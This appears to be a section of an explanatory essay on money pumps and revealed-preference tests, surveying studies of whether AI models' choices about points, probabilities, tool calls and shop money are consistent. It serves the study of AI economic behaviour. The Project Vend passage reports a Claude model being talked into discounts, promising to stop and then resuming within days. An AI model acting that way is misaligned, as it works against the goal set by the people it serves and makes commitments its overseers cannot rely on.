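Arbital's claim is only about how advanced agents will look to humans, since an agent can probably avoid any mistake that would lose it resources and that a human could predict. It may still make mistakes that no human could predict, and a more capable trader might exploit them. Bales mentions that an adversary might also obtain an AI's source code. A trader with a copy of the coding agent could test a million series of offers on the copy, then make the real agent the offers that worked. Whether an agent is safe from exploitation can therefore depend on the trader.

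To profit from the agent, a trader must also be able to collect what it loses. When the coding agent uses 3,000 tokens to go round its circle, nobody else receives them. Yudkowsky allows for such losses in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, suggesting that the penny in a money pump could stand for time the agent has used up. Money in a company account, by contrast, can change hands. If the agent pays the trader $3 to go round the circle, the trader gains $3 and the company loses it, but the agent loses something only if it wanted the company to keep the money.

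## What have tests of AI models used as the resource, and what did they find?

Economists can calculate how much a money pump could take from a shopper without running one, by looking at what she buys with her own money at different prices. Since 2023, researchers have given AI models similar tests, but often the prompt only states that the model has 100 points to spend.

### From receipts to a money pump

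Suppose a diner has $4 for lunch each day. On Monday a slice of pizza costs $1 and a salad $2, and she buys two salads. On Tuesday a slice costs $2 and a salad $1, and she buys two slices. On each day, the lunch she bought on the other day would have cost only $2.

A trader could buy the lunches she turned down, two slices on Monday and two salads on Tuesday, for $4 in all. If the prices keep alternating, he can sell her the two salads the next Monday and the two slices the next Tuesday, for $4 a pair. He makes a $4 profit for every $8 she spends.

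Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, call this share the money pump index, which is 50% for the diner. Suppose a shopper buys bundle x₁ at prices p₁, x₂ at prices p₂ and so on up to xₙ, and could each time have afforded the next bundle in the cycle. If p·x is the cost of bundle x at prices p, the index is

[p₁·(x₁ − x₂) + p₂·(x₂ − x₃) + … + pₙ·(xₙ − x₁)] / [p₁·x₁ + p₂·x₂ + … + pₙ·xₙ].

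The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) says that if a shopper has bought x when she could have afforded y, or a chain of such choices leads from x to y, she must never buy y when x would have cost less. The diner violates it. In 1967 the economist S. N. Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous, concave utility function, for which more of every good is better, explains them all. Both conditions are also equivalent to the existence of numbers uₜ and λₜ, with every λₜ positive, such that

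uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ)

for every pair of purchases s and t. Here uₜ is the utility of the bundle she bought at time t, and λₜ is the shadow price of money then, or how much another dollar would have been worth to her. The diner's two lunches would require

u₂ − u₁ ≤ −2λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −2λ₂.

Adding these gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible. The utilities cancel as they did in the result about prices around a loop, but that result treated a dollar as worth the same throughout, while Afriat's theorem allows its value to change. Suppose someone buys five coffees at $2 each just after payday and one coffee at $1 just before the next. A trader who did the opposite could make $4 from her, but she satisfies GARP, since she may need her money more at the end of the month. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) accordingly discusses two notions of the money pump, which correspond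 to two notions of maximizing utility.

The theorem needs only one assumption about what the shopper wants, which is that for any bundle, there is another close to it that she would like better. Without this assumption, a utility function that gave every bundle the same value would fit any purchases. We don't have to say which goods she wants more of. Andrews explains that if any utility function that meets this assumption fits her purchases, so does one for which more of everything is better.

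### How bad is a violation?

Afriat also proposed a score, now called the critical cost efficiency index. Another bundle counts as affordable only if it would have cost at most a fraction e of what the shopper spent that time. The score is the largest e at which the contradiction disappears. It is 0.5 for the diner, because the lunch she turned down cost half of what she spent, and 1 for anyone who satisfies GARP.

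Afriat's efficiency score and the money pump index can give very different results. Suppose a shopper buys ten apples for $10 when a melon costs $9.90, and later buys a melon for $10 when ten apples cost $2. Cutting her budget by just over 1% removes the first comparison, which resolves the contradiction, so her efficiency score is 0.99. But a trader could make 10 cents from the first purchase and $8 from the second, so her money pump index is 40.5% ($8.10 of the $20 she spent). Echenique and colleagues point out that Afriat's score depends only on the comparison that is easiest to remove, whereas their index adds up the trader's gains from every comparison in the cycle.

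Echenique and colleagues applied their index to two years of grocery purchases by 494 households in an American city. Of these, 396 violated GARP, but the typical index was only about 6%, or $12.80 of an average monthly food bill of $213. Because of coupons, shoppers sometimes paid less than the recorded price, and a statistical test found that errors of that size could account for every violation. The test assumes that an extra dollar was worth the same to a household at each purchase, and it tends to miss real violations. The trader is hypothetical, and they take no position on whether anyone could exploit such households in practice.

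Passing the test can mean little. When Echenique and colleagues replaced the households' purchases with random ones, only three or four of the 494 violated GARP. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) gives a general reason. It proves that if the number of purchases stays fixed, the share of possible choices that violate GARP shrinks exponentially as the number of goods grows. Most random choices spread the money thinly over all the goods, and a violation requires spending that leans towards particular goods. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues show, in a comment with the same title as the original article, that computing the mean or median of the index is impractical for large sets of purchases.

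### A hundred points to spend

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave this test to GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. They told it to act as a human decision maker and divide 100 points between two goods in each of 25 rounds, with different prices. The test had four versions, in which the goods were two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for itself and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. They ran each version 100 times and gave the same tasks to 347 people. The table shows the average efficiency scores.

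| Goods | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prices the other way round | GPT-3.5, 11 fixed options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Now or later | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Self or stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

For the first two columns of scores, the prompt stated how many units one point would buy. For the next column, it stated how many points one unit cost. The budget was the same, but the model's score fell in every domain. People's scores also fell, but by less. Random choices would nearly always have violated GARP in these tasks, so the high scores with the original wording weren't due to an easy test.

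Still, an agent can score perfectly without caring about either good. An agent that always spent half its points on meat and half on tomatoes would fit a standard utility function exactly. GPT-3.5 did shift its spending towards whatever was cheaper, but Chen and colleagues suspect that when the wording was unfamiliar, it fell back on habits picked up from text, like "50-50 split". The model never received any of the goods it spent points on. It treated points as scarce because the prompt described them that way, and it did so reliably only when prices were written in one particular way.

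Later studies found mixed results. Andrews reports that in a 2025 study by Wen, assigning a model a role such as "biotechnology expert" made it satisfy GARP much less often. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025), ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and 3 generally chose transitively, and the exceptions were all versions tuned for chat or for following instructions. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger and more advanced models respond more like people in tasks about preferences. People often violate independence, so responding more like them doesn't mean responding more consistently. Andrews describes a 2026 study by Tak and colleagues that found widespread violations of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but fewer when models used more tokens for reasoning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes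 that such results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject.

### Prices without payments

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) used no budget. It asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility to each outcome, so that a larger gap in utility meant a model chose the outcome with the higher utility more reliably. It reports that more capable models' choices fit a single utility function better, and it derives exchange rates from the fitted utilities. For example, if a model is equally likely to choose saving 10 people in one country or 15 in another, it values each person in the first country one and a half times as much. Such a rate resembles the price Robert put on a life, except that the model gives up nothing when it names an outcome, while Robert had a limited budget and anything he spent elsewhere could not go to a patient.

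The method assumes that a model has one ranking and that any inconsistency is random noise. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests this assumption. If a model usually picks A over B and B over C, strong stochastic transitivity requires it to pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, asked whom to sacrifice in an unavoidable accident, chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but chose the old woman over the athlete by a wide margin. In every combination of model and dataset, the inconsistencies were larger than noise around a single ranking could plausibly explain.

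The fitted utilities are still useful for predicting choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the procedure with seven models, and the utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of choices that the fit hadn't used. A single ranking can predict most choices even if the rest follow a pattern rather than being noise. Such a pattern matters for a money pump because a trader needs only one reliable cycle.

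Another objection concerns the order of the options. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments described by their average return and their risk. They made each model answer with a single token, whose probability depends on internal scores called logits. If the options have logits u(A) and u(B), the odds of choosing A over B are

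exp([u(A) − u(B)] / τ),

where τ, the temperature, sets how random the choice is. A gap of 2 at a temperature of 1, for example, gives an 88% chance of A.

The models' rankings were almost perfectly transitive, and they rejected investments that were worse in both respects. But moving an option to another place in the list could change its score, and so could adding a third investment that nobody should choose. Suppose moving an option lowers its score by 1. If it was ahead by 2, the model still picks it 73% of the time, but if it was ahead by only 0.5, its chance of being picked falls from 62% to 38%. An exchange rate is the point at which a model is indifferent between the options, so their order can affect its choice most there. Testers can average over both orders, but the model may not follow the resulting exchange rate in either one.

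The models in this experiment consistently treated return as good and risk as bad, though any return would belong to the person they were investing for. Buchanan and Foster also trained one model to take a chosen level of risk, and it did so accurately. A developer may therefore be able to change the attitude to risk that a test finds, and that attitude tells us little about what the model would want for itself.

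### Points, pain and promised rewards

We learn more if a model has to give something up. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) had models play a game for points and told them that some choices would bring pain or pleasure of a given intensity. Suppose the best choice earns 3 points and the next best earns 2. If a model chooses the 3 points when the prompt attaches level 5 pain to them, but chooses the 2 points when the pain is level 6, it values avoiding level 6 pain at more than one point.

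Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Command R+, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each switched in this way in at least one version of the game. Llama 3.1-405b was somewhat sensitive to intensity. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 gave up points to avoid pain however mild, but tended to prefer points to pleasure however intense, so an observer couldn't find a threshold for them.

A model that switches is treating points as the diner treats her dollars, as something worth having but sometimes worth giving up. However, the points and the pain exist only in the prompt. A model that had only learned how a person would answer could switch at the same threshold, and a lower score had no effect on any model after the game.

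Zhou and Ackerman tested whether preferences carry over to other behaviour. They fitted each model's utilities for outcomes such as saving lives in a particular country or passing a policy, then asked the model for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. The prompt said that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome, which was one the model ranked highly in one version and one it ranked low in the other. Other models judged the work without seeing the promised outcome.

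Work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. The judges could recognize better work, because models urged to try hard won 76.8% of the time. The models also responded to what the sponsor would fund. When the prize would go to something plainly harmful, their work won only 40.5% of the time against work for no stated cause.

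So the models named a preferred outcome consistently but wouldn't work harder to get it. This is the clearest evidence that a fitted utility function needn't identify anything the model treats as a resource. It isn't conclusive, since a model may doubt that the sponsor exists, or may respond to a reward in a longer task where working harder means giving something up. Zhou and Ackerman describe a related 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and what they refused to do, but the preferences had mixed or no effects on how well the models worked.

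### Betting against a model

Andrews cites Chadwick and colleagues (2025) as observing that models' inconsistent probabilities and intransitive rankings leave them open to Dutch books and money pumps. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) showed 15 models a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked how likely the next return was to fall in various ranges, with each question in a separate session. They then calculated the largest profit per dollar staked that a bookmaker could guarantee by betting at the stated probabilities.

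In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to one or the other. The first two add up to only 0.7833. A bookmaker who stakes a third of a dollar on each of the two separate events, and a third against the combined one, gains

(0.8167 − 0.7833) / 3 ≈ 0.011

dollars whatever happens. The average guaranteed profit on a dollar ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Models with smaller guaranteed losses also tended to forecast more accurately, though they differed much less in accuracy. The prompt mattered a great deal. Adding a news headline made the probabilities less consistent, and irrelevant details could increase the guaranteed profit tenfold.

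No model lost any money, and Andrews and Sarkar describe the profits as a measure of inconsistency. We can calculate this measure without bets, by finding the smallest amount such that changing each probability by no more than that amount can make them consistent. In the example, raising the two separate probabilities by 0.011 and lowering the combined one by 0.011 is enough. The dollars are therefore only a unit, and the test doesn't measure whether a model would mind losing them.

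The separate sessions are also a problem, because a bookmaker would have to bet with 14 instances of the model, none of which had access to the others' answers. Each instance might have answered consistently if it had been asked all 14 questions. The sure loss falls on whoever covers the bets of all the instances, such as a company that lets them trade from one account.

### Agents that run shops

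Money in an account seems most similar to the diner's dollars. In Anthropic's Project Vend, which began in 2025, a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's office with real money. It priced some goods below cost and let employees talk it into discounts. It said it would stop giving discounts, but resumed within days. A customer who gets repeated discounts is in a position much like that of the waiter in a money pump.

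But Claude might have lost money even if its preferences were consistent. It might have cared more about pleasing customers than about the balance, although its job was to make a profit. Or it might have wanted the profit but misjudged its costs or forgotten its own decision.

In *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent runs a simulated vending machine. Every step is simple, but performance often deteriorates over long runs. *Vending-Bench* measures what it calls "long-term coherence", the ability to keep doing a task for a long time, which is different from having preferences without cycles. An agent that forgets a delivery and orders the same stock twice wastes money because its memory failed. Another agent could run the machine profitably despite cyclic preferences about flavours of crisps, if no supplier ever exploited them.

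Vending-Bench 2 extends the simulation to a year, and in its Arena version several agents compete, each with its own vending machine (*AutoVend*, 2026). Other benchmarks simulate online shops and supermarkets. Most judge an agent mainly by how much money it ends up with, but *AutoVend* points out that final results alone reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. Business Arena, a 2026 benchmark, therefore traces gains and losses to particular actions, which would help an observer tell a bad forecast from a pointless purchase. A high balance still shows only that an agent can pursue money when instructed to, and the same agent might give the money away if instructed to do that.

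### Agents with a limited number of calls

Tests that cap tool calls come closer to imposing a real limit, because an agent that has used up its calls can't make any more. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered difficult questions by searching the web. With up to 30 calls to each tool, it averaged 13.8 searches and answered 10.5% correctly. With up to 100, it averaged 14.2 searches and answered 12.6% correctly. It hardly used the extra calls because it usually stopped when it had an apparent answer or appeared to be stuck.

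When the experimenters showed the model how many calls it had left, its accuracy with 100 calls rose to 14.6%. With the same display and only 10 calls, it answered 12.8% of questions correctly at 6.8 cents a question, compared with 9.9 cents for the version with 100 calls and no display. Further calls were useful to the task, but the model had been failing to use them well without the display. An observer who inferred their value from that behaviour alone might have given them a shadow price of zero, which would have been too low.

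Agents also overspend. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gave each tool its own price and each task a strict budget. Strong models often exceeded the budget through repeated retries and fruitless searches, even when they saw their spending after every call. Lin and colleagues found that agents' skill at a task correlated only weakly with their skill at predicting its cost (about 0.35). Even after training, the actual remaining cost fell within an agent's predicted range at most 47% of the time.

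*EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) tests more directly whether an agent takes a limit into account. Each action in its 304 tasks has a price, and one set of tests uses budgets above and below the price of the best tool. Suppose a quick search costs 1 credit and is right 60% of the time, while an expert costs 5 credits and is right 95% of the time. An agent whose only goal is a correct answer should search when it has 4 credits and ask the expert when it has 6. If its choice doesn't change, it is ignoring the budget or misjudging the tools.

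If the model does change its choice, it is treating credits as a means to an answer, not just repeating that they are valuable. A tester could check whether it also treats leftover credits as worth keeping by letting it carry them into a later task and seeing whether it then stops spending credits on help it doesn't need.
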